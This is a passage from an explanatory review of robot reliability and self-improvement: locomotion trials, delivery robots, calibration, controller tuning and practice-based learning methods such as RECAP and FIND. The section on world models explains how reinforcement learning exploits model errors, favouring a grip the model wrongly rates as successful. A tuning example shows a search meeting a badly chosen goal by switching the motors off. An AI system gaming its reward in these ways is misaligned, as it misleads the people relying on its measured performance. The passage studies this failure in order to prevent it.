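Legged robots are much better at walking than these robots are at following directions. In *STEP* (2026), a humanoid completed 98 of 100 trials that included 20 cm stairs, a 40 cm platform, a 70 cm gap and stepping stones. The trials also included walking backwards up and down lower stairs, with no camera view of the steps. The humanoid in *FastStair* (2026) climbed 33 outdoor steps within 12 seconds, and the one in *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) managed six real staircases with different dimensions.

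Longer walks are a better test of endurance. *SSR* (2026) reports one walk in which a humanoid covered 1.3 km of an industrial park in 40 minutes, crossing stairs, high platforms and grassy slopes without a misstep. In *RPL* (2026), another humanoid attempted a 50 m course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones ten times, and a single misstep ended the attempt. It finished six times, three with a 2 kg load and three without.

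Simulation can miss the cause of a fall completely. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) compares a policy trained to keep its feet away from the edges of steps with one that lacked this training:

| | Trained to avoid edges | Not trained to avoid edges |
|---|---|---|
| Up stairs, simulated | 100% | 100% |
| Up stairs, real | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Down stairs, simulated | 99.95% | 99.82% |
| Down stairs, real | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

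The two policies looked equally reliable in simulation, but in reality the untrained one sometimes put its foot on an edge, and the robot slipped and fell. Over both directions, the untrained policy succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the other in all 20, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. The untrained policy had also placed less of each foot on the step in simulation, which was a warning sign, but this did not lower its success rate there.

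A walking policy of this kind usually receives its speed and direction from a person or from other software. Fewer tests combine walking with finding the way. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) describes two long hikes by a legged robot in the Swiss Alps. On one, it walked along the edge of a small lake, down gravel and forest paths, and through streets to a cable car station. The robot could handle the terrain, but people had to step in twice for safety, both times at construction zones that had changed the route. They stepped in once after the robot had walked into an obstruction, and once when an error in the planned route would have taken it onto dangerous ground.

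Forests without paths are harder to navigate. In *DigiForest* (2026), a four-legged robot surveying trees in Switzerland travelled 102.5 m on average between interventions, on a route of 152 m. The team had chosen a plot with relatively little undergrowth, because grass and bushes elsewhere were about as tall as the robot. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), which covers five campaigns in Finland, the UK and Switzerland, also identifies dense undergrowth as the main challenge. It concludes that the robots most need to improve at finding a way through their immediate surroundings.

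### Delivery robots on pavements

Delivery robots have been used in public places far more than any other kind of robot. Baemin, a South Korean food delivery platform, runs more than 20 of them from a shop in Seoul's Gangnam district. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that they cover over 7,000 km a month and deliver up to about 2.5 km from the shop. *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026) reports that they have driven more than 40,000 km autonomously in total.

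The 99.2% is a share of distance, although the headline suggests otherwise. On a 2 km trip, the remaining 0.8% is 16 m, which could be one difficult crossing on every delivery. Lee reports that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level, but doesn't give that level. One remote operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three. For comparison, *CostNav* (2025) cites an older estimate by the American company Serve Robotics that its robots could navigate over 80% of their environment autonomously.

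*SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) counted failures instead of distance. It tested nine learned policies in simulated streets, each with only a camera and no detailed map. The best policy failed 0.68 times per 100 m, which would mean 13.6 takeovers on a 2 km delivery. If each takeover lasted only one metre, the robot would still have driven 99.3% of the distance by itself. The share of distance driven autonomously can therefore be high even when a robot needs help every 150 m.

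Baemin's robots probably need help much less often, since they work in one district with detailed maps. Their software uses data from daily deliveries to update the maps with changes such as new construction work. The robots are a good example of reliability in a prepared area, but their performance there is weak evidence of how they would do in another city.

*From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy called FlowPilot that uses one camera and GPS. On 16 real routes totalling about 2.8 km, a person was in control for 1.2% of the distance, or about 34 m. An earlier version, trained without operators' corrections, needed a person for 2.0%. In simulation, that earlier version completed only 42% of 20 m stretches with obstacles. The street and simulation results are hard to compare because a collision ended a simulated run, whereas on the street a person took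 over before the robot hit anything.

People are the hardest thing for robots to handle on a pavement. In *SidewalkBench*, the nine policies succeeded 43% of the time on average when a pedestrian overtook the robot, 17% when people stood talking in its way, and 12% when they were queueing. The average was 4% at crossings with pedestrians and 2% when somebody signalled the robot to stop. The policy that did best on long routes succeeded in 95% of the overtaking tests and none of the crossing tests.

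Some of these failures come from a lack of suitable training. After Liu and colleagues trained FlowPilot on simulated crossings and stop signals, its success rate in small real-world tests rose from 0% to 40% for crossings and from 0% to 50% for signals. It still failed at least half the time on both tasks, so it needs supervision.

Robots can also get in each other's way. *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (ABC7 Los Angeles, September 2026) reported that several Coco delivery robots had blocked a pavement because they all changed route at once as they left their station. Tests of a single robot cannot reveal this kind of failure.

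### Glass, moved furniture, lifts and memory

Other failures come from what the sensors miss. A laser pulse can pass through clean glass and return from the wall behind it, so the map shows free space where there is a glass door. A mirror can make the map show a room that doesn't exist. Cameras have similar trouble, and He and colleagues found that FlowPilot did worse near reflective obstacles and surfaces without texture. All of CLASH's collisions happened in two places where the steps were lower than the level its LiDAR scanned, so the map showed the steps as flat floor.

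Rearranged rooms are a problem for both map-based and learned navigation. A robot with a map may not recognise where it is after someone moves the sofa. Most learned navigators train in simulated buildings where nothing changes during a run. Wang, Sheng and colleagues found that a robot might change its route unpredictably when an object relevant to the goal was moved or hidden.

A robot can also lose its position in places that look alike, such as rows of trees or identical corridors. Its sensor readings may match several points on the map equally well, and if it picks the wrong one, it will follow a route planned from the wrong position.

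Lifts are as much an organisational problem as a technical one. The care-home robot tested by Schulze and colleagues could already ride them. In the Korean interview *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* by 전 (2026), Baemin's head of robotics, Kim Byung-oh, said that its robots can use lifts and open shared entrances, but that getting this to work in real buildings is harder because it requires cooperation from construction firms and others, and residents have to bear some of the cost. For now, Baemin's customers come down to the ground floor. Yogiyo, a rival platform, has been testing delivery to individual flats in one Seoul apartment complex since late 2025, according to *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상* by 전 (2026).

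Long tasks require the robot to remember where it has been. CLASH stores a graph of the places it has visited, but it failed all ten instructions that involved going somewhere and coming back, while JanusVLN completed two. Wang, Sheng and colleagues think this was mainly because many of these instructions didn't make clear when the robot had finished, so it often passed through the right place and kept going.

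*MemVLN* (2026) tested memory more directly on a humanoid. With a memory module, the robot completed 9 of 30 runs, and the full system completed 12. Further training on 24 real demonstrations raised this to 14, but a difference of two runs could easily be due to chance.

### Recovery and calls for help

When the way is blocked, standard navigation software tries simple remedies first. It erases temporary obstacles from the map in case they are gone, turns the robot to get a new view, backs it up and plans another route. A robot that has lost its position can spread its guesses over the whole map and move around until only one group of them still fits its sensor readings. CLASH can return to an earlier point in its graph and try another direction. A humanoid that has fallen down a staircase has fewer options, and it may have damaged itself or hurt someone.

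As with chores, none of this helps unless the robot recognises the problem. Baemin's operators used to watch every robot continuously. Now they are given a task only when a robot needs help, so one person can oversee more than 20. This works when a robot stops at a blocked pavement, but less well when it doesn't recognise the danger, as with the robot in the Alps, which had people nearby to step in.

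Wang, Sheng and colleagues recommend that language-guided robots operate only with a separate collision check, an emergency stop, conservative speeds and planning that accounts for people. The navigation figures also omit some human help. In one busy part of Seoul studied in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), an employee of the robot company handed the food to the outdoor robot on the ground floor before it could set off.

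## Calibration and automatic tuning

Many of the failures in doorways and corridors began with an incorrect value. For example, Schulze and colleagues' care-home robot pressed too hard on a door when its estimate of the hinges shifted. A robot can correct some of these values by itself. This is the narrowest form of self-improvement, because the robot adjusts only a few values, such as the position of a camera or the stiffness of a joint, within a design set by engineers.

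### Calibrating cameras and joints

A camera beside a robot arm measures where a cup is relative to the camera, but to reach the cup, the robot needs the position relative to its own base. The two are related by

$$x_{\text{cam}} = T\,x_{\text{base}}$$

T is a transform with six adjustable numbers, three for the camera's position and three for its direction. A one-degree error in direction shifts a point one metre away by 1.7 cm, which is enough to miss a door handle.

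Traditionally, an operator attaches a checkerboard to the robot's hand, moves the arm through a series of poses, and repeats this whenever somebody bumps the camera. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard No More*, use the arm in place of the board. Their software has a model of the arm's shape and reads its joint angles, so for any guess at T it can compute what a depth camera should see. It starts with 648 guesses, adjusts each to fit an image, then holds them fixed while the arm moves. A wrong guess can fit a single view, because one part of the arm may look like another. In three recordings where this happened, the best guess was 33 to 44 cm off after the first image and at most 3.1 cm off after the eighth.

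A policy trained in simulation chooses the arm poses that should give the most information. The team tested it on a real arm with the camera in 25 different positions, allowing eight moves each time:

| Method | Error below 2 cm | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Poses chosen by the policy | 19 of 25 | 1.49 cm |
| Fixed circular movement | 15 of 25 | 1.79 cm |
| Checkerboard | 10 of 25 | 2.34 cm |

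The checkerboard gave no result at six positions, mostly because it looked too small from far away. The policy's lead over the circular movement is only four positions, which could be chance. The reference measurements also came from a calibration board, so differences of a few millimetres mean little.

Each calibration takes about two minutes of computing. When the team moved the camera by 6 to 55 cm during a recording, the error fell back below 3 cm within four images in 23 of 25 cases. The software can't yet detect when it has too little evidence, so it would give no warning in the other two cases. Another system, *ARC-Calib* (2025), plans its own exploratory movements and needs no markers or previously trained model.

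Zhang and colleagues' method relies on correct joint readings, which robots with imprecise motors don't have. If the shoulder reading is off by one degree, a hand 80 cm away is 1.4 cm out of place. *Fiducial Exoskeletons* (2026) puts visual markers on each link of the arm, so a single image is enough to work out the joint angles without the motors' readings. The difference between the angle in the image and the motor's reading is the offset to correct.

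A robot that saves these corrections keeps them after a reset, and they stay valid until the camera or joint shifts again. Calibration therefore fits L1, a lasting gain in ability, on Han and colleagues' scale. The evidence for the gain is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues measured the error in the camera's position and did not test whether the arm then picked up more cups.

### Tuning a controller in a few trials

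The controller that drives a joint often has two gains. Stiffness sets how hard the motor pushes for each degree of error, and damping sets how strongly it resists fast movement. Too much stiffness makes the arm overshoot and shake, and too much damping makes it sluggish. Engineers usually find a good pair by trial and error.

Bayesian optimisation automates the search. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, explain how it works. Each trial produces one number, the cost, such as the arm's average distance from its intended path. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts the cost μ of every untested setting θ, along with an uncertainty σ, which is larger for settings far from those already tested. A simple acquisition rule picks the setting for the next trial:

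$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\,\big[\mu_k(\theta) - \beta\,\sigma_k(\theta)\big]$$

The rule favours settings that look good and settings about which the model is unsure. The number β determines how much the uncertainty counts.

Suppose a robot has tried six pairs of gains, β is 2, and the model makes these predictions for four new pairs:

| Stiffness, damping | Predicted cost | Uncertainty | Score (μ − 2σ) | Pessimistic overshoot |
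|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 6° |
| 60, 1.2 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 8° |
| 80, 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12° |
| 120, 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 20° |

The robot tries 80 and 1.5 next because that pair has the lowest score, 4.5 − 2 × 0.8 = 2.9. If β were 0, it would choose 50 and 1.0, which has the lowest predicted cost, but it would learn little from the trial. After the trial, the software adds the measured cost to its data, updates the model and applies the rule again.

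The safe variant also models a quantity that must stay below a limit, such as how far the arm overshoots. It allows a setting only if the predicted value plus β times the uncertainty is within the limit. In the table, the predicted overshoot for 80 and 1.5 is 6°, with an uncertainty of 3°, so with β = 2 the total is 6 + 2 × 3 = 12°. If the limit is 10°, the robot has to try 60 and 1.2 instead. A good result there would reduce the uncertainty about 80 and 1.5, and the software might then allow that setting. The set of allowed settings grows this way from a first setting that people must already know is safe.

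The mathematical safety guarantee depends on assumptions about how abruptly performance can change between settings. According to Stenger and colleagues, most users set β to 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee, though the search may still be usefully cautious. In one autonomous racing study, the system broke its safety limits because the model's own settings were wrong.

The first use on a robot, in 2007, tuned a walking gait. Stenger and colleagues found 110 studies that tuned real hardware, including one on opening a door. The great majority of these adjusted fewer than ten numbers. Tens of trials can be enough, whereas reinforcement learning with a large neural network typically needs millions of interactions. But 26 of the studies used laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums, and the field has no standard benchmark, so it is hard to say how much tuning usually helps.

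This method also fits L1, because the robot keeps the gains for later tasks. These gains can become outdated as the robot's motors wear, but only two of the 110 studies tracked changes over time.

### Adapting to a load or slippery ground

A robot that steps onto oil has no time for a series of trials. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rapid motor adaptation, which lets a four-legged robot adjust within a fraction of a second.

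The training takes place in simulation. First, a walking policy learns by reinforcement learning while it receives the true friction, load, motor strength and similar facts. An encoder compresses these from 17 numbers to eight, written z. Another network, f, then learns to estimate z from the robot's recent movements. This is possible because a leg under a heavy load moves differently from an unloaded leg that receives the same command. On the real robot, the two networks work together:

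$$\hat z_t = f(s_{t-50:t-1},\,a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t,\,a_{t-1},\,\hat z_t)$$

Here, s is what the robot senses about its own body, a is the command to its joints, and the 50 past readings cover half a second. The policy π responds to the estimate without changing its parameters, and the method needs no practice on the real robot.

Kumar and colleagues' 12 kg robot could carry up to 12 kg with a high success rate, and it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. With its adaptation network switched off, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kg but failed to move forward.

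A newer version, by Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, estimates the weight of the robot's trunk and the range of each joint within about 0.4 seconds. The team tested it on a 15.7 kg robot, with ten trials per condition. The published scores are relative to a success rate of 80%, and converting them back gives these rates:

| Change to the robot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
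|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |
| One leg's joints restricted to 30% of their range | 20% | 80% |
| One leg's joints restricted to 10% of their range | 0% | 30% |

When one leg was restricted, the robot kept that foot on the ground and used the leg as a crutch. Li and colleagues describe the walking as stable even with the 5 kg load, but half of those trials failed. Adaptation helps, but the robot remains unreliable under the harder conditions.

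Robots can also estimate the properties of things they push. In *Adaptive-MHE* (2026), a four-legged robot pushed a box from smooth concrete onto a turf mat. A version with a fixed friction value pushed too weakly on the mat and stalled, while one that updated its estimate adjusted how hard it pushed.

Rapid motor adaptation is L0, adaptation within one task. Its estimate depends only on the last half second of movement, so it disappears at a reset. A robot that carried the same load yesterday has to estimate it again, but this takes only half a second.

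### Making the simulator harder

Adaptation of this kind works best when the simulated training covered similar conditions. Developers therefore use domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many versions of the simulator that differ in properties such as friction, weight and lighting. The policy may fail on a real robot if the range of variation is too narrow, but training can break down if it is too wide at the start, so *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) widens the range gradually.

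Automatic domain randomisation chooses the width according to the policy's results. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced it at OpenAI. Each property of the simulator, such as an object's size, starts at a single value, which for physical properties comes from measurements. The software repeatedly sets one property to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. After enough tests, it compares the average number of successes p̄ with two thresholds and moves the upper edge h by a fixed step Δ:

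$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} h + \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \ge t_{\text{high}} \\ h - \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \le t_{\text{low}} \end{cases}$$

When performance falls between the thresholds, the edge stays where it is. The lower edge follows the same rule in the opposite direction, so success widens the range and failure narrows it.

Over several months, the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice. It then controlled a real five-fingered hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, with no training on the real hand. An ordinary solver program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to turn them without dropping the cube.

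Recent systems still make the simulation harder as the robot succeeds. In *LUCID* (2026), each simulated environment has a difficulty from 0 to 10, which rises when the robot succeeds and falls when it fails. *ADEPT* (2026) widens the ranges of simulated properties when the success rate passes a threshold, but only up to limits that its developers set, such as three times an object's normal weight. These adjustments do not test whether the simulator resembles the real world. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes two methods that use real data to set the ranges. SimOpt changes them until simulated movements match recorded real ones, and BayRn selects them by Bayesian optimisation, based on results from the real robot.

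The trained policy survives a reset, so this method can support a claim at L1. It comes closer than the other methods to changing the improver, because the ranges determine what the policy trains on. But the rule that adjusts the ranges stays the same, so the improver has not changed by Han and colleagues' definition.

### Why the improvement levels off

In controller tuning, people choose the set Θ of settings that the robot may try. Stenger and colleagues measure how far the search still is from the best of them after k trials:

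$$r_k = J(\hat\theta_k) - \min_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\theta)$$

J is the expected cost and θ̂ is the setting that the search recommends. More trials can bring r close to zero, but they can't lower the minimum cost, which depends on the controller and the set of settings. For example, the one-armed care-home robot has no second hand to hold a self-closing door, and tuning its gains can't change that.

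Kumar and colleagues measured a similar ceiling in simulation. Their robot succeeded 52.1% of the time without adaptation, 73.5% with it, and 76.2% when the policy received the true values instead of estimates. Adaptation therefore achieved almost 90% of the gain that perfect estimates would give. Preventing most of the remaining failures would require some other change. Kumar and colleagues suggest adding a camera, since their robot couldn't see the steps and rocks in front of it.

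Calibration also levels off. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the median error fell only from 1.67 cm to 1.49 cm over eight moves. With the fixed circular movement, it fell from 1.79 cm to 1.51 cm by the fourth move and then rose back to 1.79 cm, so extra data did not always help.

People also choose the goal, and a search can perfectly meet a badly chosen one. Stenger and colleagues give the example of tuning a controller to minimize energy use, with no limit on its tracking error. The best solution is to set every gain to zero, so the motors do nothing. More trials would just confirm this solution, because the search measures only energy.

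Tuning more parameters can make better performance possible, but the search then needs far more data. Bayesian optimisation can also tune the settings of another learning method, such as the learning rate in reinforcement learning. These settings are part of the method that improves the robot, so this is a borderline case of recursive self-improvement. The gains still level off if people fix the list of settings, their ranges and the goal.

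Sometimes the policy itself has to change. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a walking policy trained with ordinary randomisation failed every real trial, both with a 15 kg load and on an oily sheet. The developers collected about 30 minutes of real data for each condition, used it to correct a learned model of the robot's movements, and trained the policy further in that model. The new policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil.

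## Learning from the robot's own practice

Once tuning has reached its limit, the policy itself has to change, and the robot's own attempts can provide the training data. Unlike demonstrations, these attempts include the unfamiliar situations that follow the robot's small errors, where it is more likely to make a bigger one. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π*0.6*, these chains of errors explain why imitation easily gets a robot to succeed half the time but very rarely gets it to succeed every time.

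### The practice loop

When a robot practises, it attempts a task, a person or program judges the outcome, someone resets the scene, training updates the policy, and the robot tries again. People can help at almost every step. They usually record demonstrations first, because a robot that never succeeds has no good attempts to learn from. During an attempt, an operator may take over to correct a mistake. If a person then spends one minute labelling each attempt as a success or failure and resetting the scene, 600 attempts require ten hours of human work.

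Training also needs a rule for which movements to encourage. A policy that copied all its own attempts would keep repeating its mistakes. Copying only the successful ones is better, but it discards the failures and treats clumsy movements in a successful attempt as good examples.

The underlying difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which movement caused the outcome. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot grips it at the wrong angle, it may struggle to insert it later. A label for the whole attempt doesn't show that the grip was the mistake.

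### How RECAP marks good and bad movements

RECAP, the method behind π\*0.6, handles credit assignment with a second network called a value model, which estimates how far each moment is from success. It starts from a simple reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

C is a large number, so failures score very badly. In a successful attempt, the rewards from any step onwards add up to minus the number of steps left. The value model V learns to predict this sum from the camera images and the instruction.

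The software then calculates the advantage of a movement, which is how much better or worse things went than the value model expected:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k \;+\; V(o_{t+N}) \;-\; V(o_t)$$

Here o is what the robot senses, a is the movement, and N is the number of steps over which the software checks progress. Suppose the value model predicts 100 more steps before the robot picks up the portafilter, so V is −100. Fifty steps later, the robot has a good grip and V is −30. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, which means the robot is 20 steps ahead of the prediction. After a poor grip, V might be −90, which gives an advantage of −40, so the grip is marked as bad even though the robot doesn't fail until later.

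RECAP compares each advantage with a threshold for the task, set at the 30th percentile of the value model's predictions. If the advantage is above the threshold, RECAP adds "Advantage: positive" to the policy's prompt. Otherwise, it adds "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive. The policy uses these labels much as π0.7 uses its quality notes, except that RECAP calculates the labels, whereas people wrote π0.7's scores. When the robot is working, the prompt always includes "Advantage: positive".

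This is how a policy can become better than the data it learned from. If a third of the recorded grips were good, a policy that imitated all of them would grip well about a third of the time, while one that can tell good grips from bad can choose good ones much more often. But it can't choose a grip that nobody has tried. RECAP finds new movements only through randomness in the policy and human corrections, and *π*0.6* identifies this as a weakness.

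After each round, Physical Intelligence retrains both networks on all the data collected for the task so far. It starts from the original pretrained models instead of the previous round's, which helps stop errors from building up.

### What RECAP achieved

The company measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The starting point was the same model after training on demonstrations of the task. On espresso and on the hardest laundry item, a button-up shirt, practice more than doubled throughput and cut the failure rate by about half or more. Three other experiments show how much practice this took:

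| Task | Practice in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no corrections | Over 90% success after one round; throughput up 50% after two |
| Assemble boxes | 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them | Throughput fell after one round, then reached twice its original level |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

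The collar experiment tested whether practice could remove one particular mistake, so each attempt began with the shirt in a position that often caused it. The result shows that a robot can fix a known fault without new demonstrations. But the experiment used only one shirt in one starting position, so it provides little evidence about how well the method works on unfamiliar clothes.

Success rates reached about 90% or more on every task except the button-up shirt. For boxes, this figure covers folding and labelling. More attempts failed when the robot had to stack the finished box. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

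The gains depend on the method as well as the extra data. Physical Intelligence applied two established reinforcement learning methods to the same laundry data, and both had far lower throughput than its own method. With one of them, the robot reached a reasonable success rate but learned to work slowly.

People still judged every attempt and reset the scenes. They also chose the tasks and decided when to stop.

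### Practice shared across a fleet

A single robot collects experience slowly. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed robots practised with one shared policy. Four restocked groceries, while the others made tea, juice and cocktails or packed shoes. They practised for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, and received updated versions of the policy as they worked. Operators took over when they judged that a robot needed correction.

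Before this online practice, the policy had already trained on stored data, including demonstrations, earlier attempts and recordings in which people deliberately explored failures. Both stages used a critic, a network that estimates how likely a movement is to lead to success. RECAP's marks show only whether a recorded movement was good, whereas a critic can also indicate how to improve it. When outcomes vary widely in similar situations, the critic's training uses more cautious estimates.

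| | Demonstrations only | After training on stored data | After online practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezer restocking | 83% | 92% | 97% |
| Average of four restocking tasks | 84% | 97% | 99% |
| Average of four long tasks | 68% | 79% | 91% |
| Average of all eight | 76% | 88% | 95% |

The freezer result is a small gain, from 92% to 97%, and reliably detecting a difference of that size would take more than 300 trials of each policy. The improvement on long tasks is larger and more convincing.

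For the long tasks, the 95% that Wang and colleagues call a success rate is a score for partial progress, with half marks for a step that needed one retry or had a small flaw. If each step went perfectly 91% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete a seven-step task perfectly about half the time.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a much larger fleet of up to 96 robots needed no further corrections from operators once practice began. Its policies had already learned from demonstrations and corrections. When an attempt failed, the software searched successful attempts for moments similar to those recorded shortly before the failed attempt ended, using up to three seconds of recordings. Training then used the matching moments from successful attempts more often. For example, if one robot dropped a phone while packing it, the shared policy could learn from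 another robot that had been in almost the same position and kept hold of the phone.

This raised the success rate on phone packaging from 79.2% (95 of 120 trials) to 98.3% (118 of 120). The trials used two robots that had not contributed any training data, so the improvement carried over to other machines of the same kind. Larger fleets generally produced better policies, but they also collected more data because each robot practised for the same length of time. People still had to label and reset every attempt, and this work grows with the fleet.

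### FIND and the choice of what to practise

A robot needs fewer resets if it can practise whatever the last attempt made possible. For example, after putting a cube into a bowl, it can practise taking the cube out. Fang, Li and colleagues built a system called FIND on this idea (*Find Something You Can't Do*, 2026). They point out that restoring a messy scene can be harder than the original task, so a robot that could reset anything might already have many of the skills it was supposed to learn.

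FIND uses one robot arm and eight tasks in four reversible pairs: putting a cube into a bowl and taking it out, stacking and unstacking cubes, opening and closing a drawer, and hanging up a mug and taking it down. Before each attempt, a general vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, looks at the scene and decides which tasks are feasible. The software then chooses among these feasible tasks F at random, with a preference for those the robot often fails:

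$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\; 1-\hat p_i), \qquad P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in F} w_j}$$

P(i) is the probability of choosing task i, and p̂ is the robot's success rate over its last 20 attempts at that task. If three tasks are feasible and their success rates are 90%, 50% and 20%, their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so the robot practises them with probabilities of 7%, 36% and 57%. The small minimum weight ε keeps tasks the robot has mastered in the rotation, so the system can detect if the robot gets worse at them.

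The vision-language model then compares images from before and after the attempt and judges whether the robot succeeded. This judgement serves as the reward for training and also updates p̂, so nobody has to label attempts during practice.

Fang and colleagues ran the whole process five times. The average success rate on the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. Human judges assessed success in separate tests, with 20 trials per task in each run. When the team removed the preference for weaker tasks, the robot improved much more slowly.

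In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to fix the scene 30 times, or about once every 12 minutes. The robot had dropped an object in an awkward position in 21 of these cases, got objects stuck together in seven, and pushed something out of reach in two. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. Fixing the scene 30 times is far less work than resetting it for all 456 attempts, but a person still has to be nearby.

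### Residual learning

FIND leaves its main policy unchanged during practice. That policy is a version of π0.5 trained on 50 demonstrations of each task. A much smaller network learns a correction, called a residual, which the software adds to each movement:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta a$$

Here a_base is the movement from π0.5, Δa is the correction, and α limits its size. Corrections start at zero, so the robot begins with its original behaviour. If π0.5 tends to close the gripper 1 cm short of a mug's handle, the small network can learn to move the gripper 1 cm further.

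Early in training, many corrections are bad. FIND therefore uses a critic Q to compare the two movements and applies the correction only if

$$Q(o, a) - Q(o, a_{\text{base}}) > \delta$$

The threshold δ sets how much better the corrected movement must look. Without this check, the robot improved substantially less.

Residual learning needs little computing power, and FIND ran on one workstation with a single graphics card. But a small correction can't provide a skill that the main policy lacks. If the robot reaches for the bowl when it should open the drawer, moving its hand by a centimetre won't help. Han and colleagues report that another method, PLD, uses residual corrections to produce better recordings and then trains the main policy on them, so that the main policy itself improves.

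### Practice inside a world model

A robot can also practise in a world model, where it can't break anything and nobody has to reset the scene. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used one that makes its predictions as video. It covered five kinds of task: stacking blocks, opening books, erasing marks, scooping snacks and drawing circles.

Each round has four steps:

1. The robot makes 50 real attempts at each kind of task, and people label the outcomes.
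2. The world model trains on these attempts, mixed with older recordings from many other tasks.
3. The policy makes 500 imagined attempts at each kind of task, and a vision-language model selects those that look successful.
4. The policy trains on the successful attempts, both real and imagined.

The imagined attempts can start from the first image from a real attempt that failed. If the robot failed to pick up a scoop, the policy can try again many times from the same starting position until one imagined attempt works.

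After two rounds, the policy's success rate was 39.2 percentage points higher than at the start. It was also 11.6 points higher than that of a policy that had learned only from its real successes, with the same number of real attempts. Real practice alone therefore accounts for most of the gain, but imagined practice also helped.

### How a policy exploits a world model's errors

World models trained mainly on demonstrations tend to be too optimistic, because demonstrations include few failures. Guo and colleagues tested this with 50 recorded interactions, 20 of which failed. A world model trained on expert demonstrations of the tasks predicted success in 11 of the 20 failures. After it was also trained on the robot's own attempts, it did so in only one. But it also became slightly too pessimistic, predicting failure in four of the 30 successes, up from two.

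Reinforcement learning makes optimism more dangerous because it searches for whatever scores best. The score Ĵ that a policy π earns in the world model is its real performance J plus the model's error e:

$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

Training can raise this sum by improving real performance or by finding movements for which the error is large. Suppose a firm grip on a mug works 70% of the time, and the model predicts this correctly. A quick pinch at the rim works 30% of the time, but the model predicts 90% because its training data contains no examples of a mug slipping. Training will favour the pinch, which raises the predicted success rate from 70% to 90% but lowers the real one from 70% to 30%.

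Small errors can also grow during an imagined attempt. *WoVR* (2026) notes that the model builds each new image on images it generated earlier. If the model draws a finger slightly too close to the handle, a later image may show the robot lifting a mug it would have missed in reality.

Guo and colleagues reduce the problem by collecting new real attempts in each round, since an updated policy may reach states that were absent from the world model's training data. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead estimates how reliable each imagined attempt is and gives doubtful ones less influence on training. This improved results on a simulated benchmark, but the estimate relies on hand-designed warning signs, such as inconsistent depth, and may miss other errors. Only tests on a real robot can show whether a policy that scores better in imagined attempts is actually better.

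### When the robot judges itself wrongly

A robot that labels its own attempts can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose its labels are correct 95% of the time, for both successes and failures. If the robot succeeds in 70% of its attempts, only about 2% of the attempts it labels as successes will be failures. If it succeeds in 20%, that share rises to about 17%. Wrong labels therefore do the most harm on difficult tasks, where the robot has the most to learn.

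GPT-5.6 Terra judged all 100 test cases correctly for FIND, and four other models got 95 to 98 right. The tasks were easy to judge from a photograph, since a drawer is visibly open or closed. Han and colleagues warn that a camera may not show whether a part has gone in far enough or whether a grip is slipping. If the world model and the judge rely on the same images, they can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. A force or touch sensor could provide a separate check.

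### When the robot gets stuck

Even with perfect labels, a robot may learn little from its successes. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied robots doing long kitchen tasks in simulation. When a policy had made no progress for some time, 97% of further tries from that point also made none, although the policy could usually do the individual steps. For instance, it might pick up a croissant and put it in a pan but never turn on the stove.

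Naming the right next step made the policy 4.6 times as likely to complete one. The team then used a vision-language model to give such instructions during practice, and trained the policy on the successful attempts with the original instruction restored. Success without a coach rose from 47.4% to 59.3%. The same amount of data from the policy's unaided successes raised it only to 51.9%. (The 59.3% came from a coach that read a description of the scene; a coach that used only camera images led to 56.8%.)

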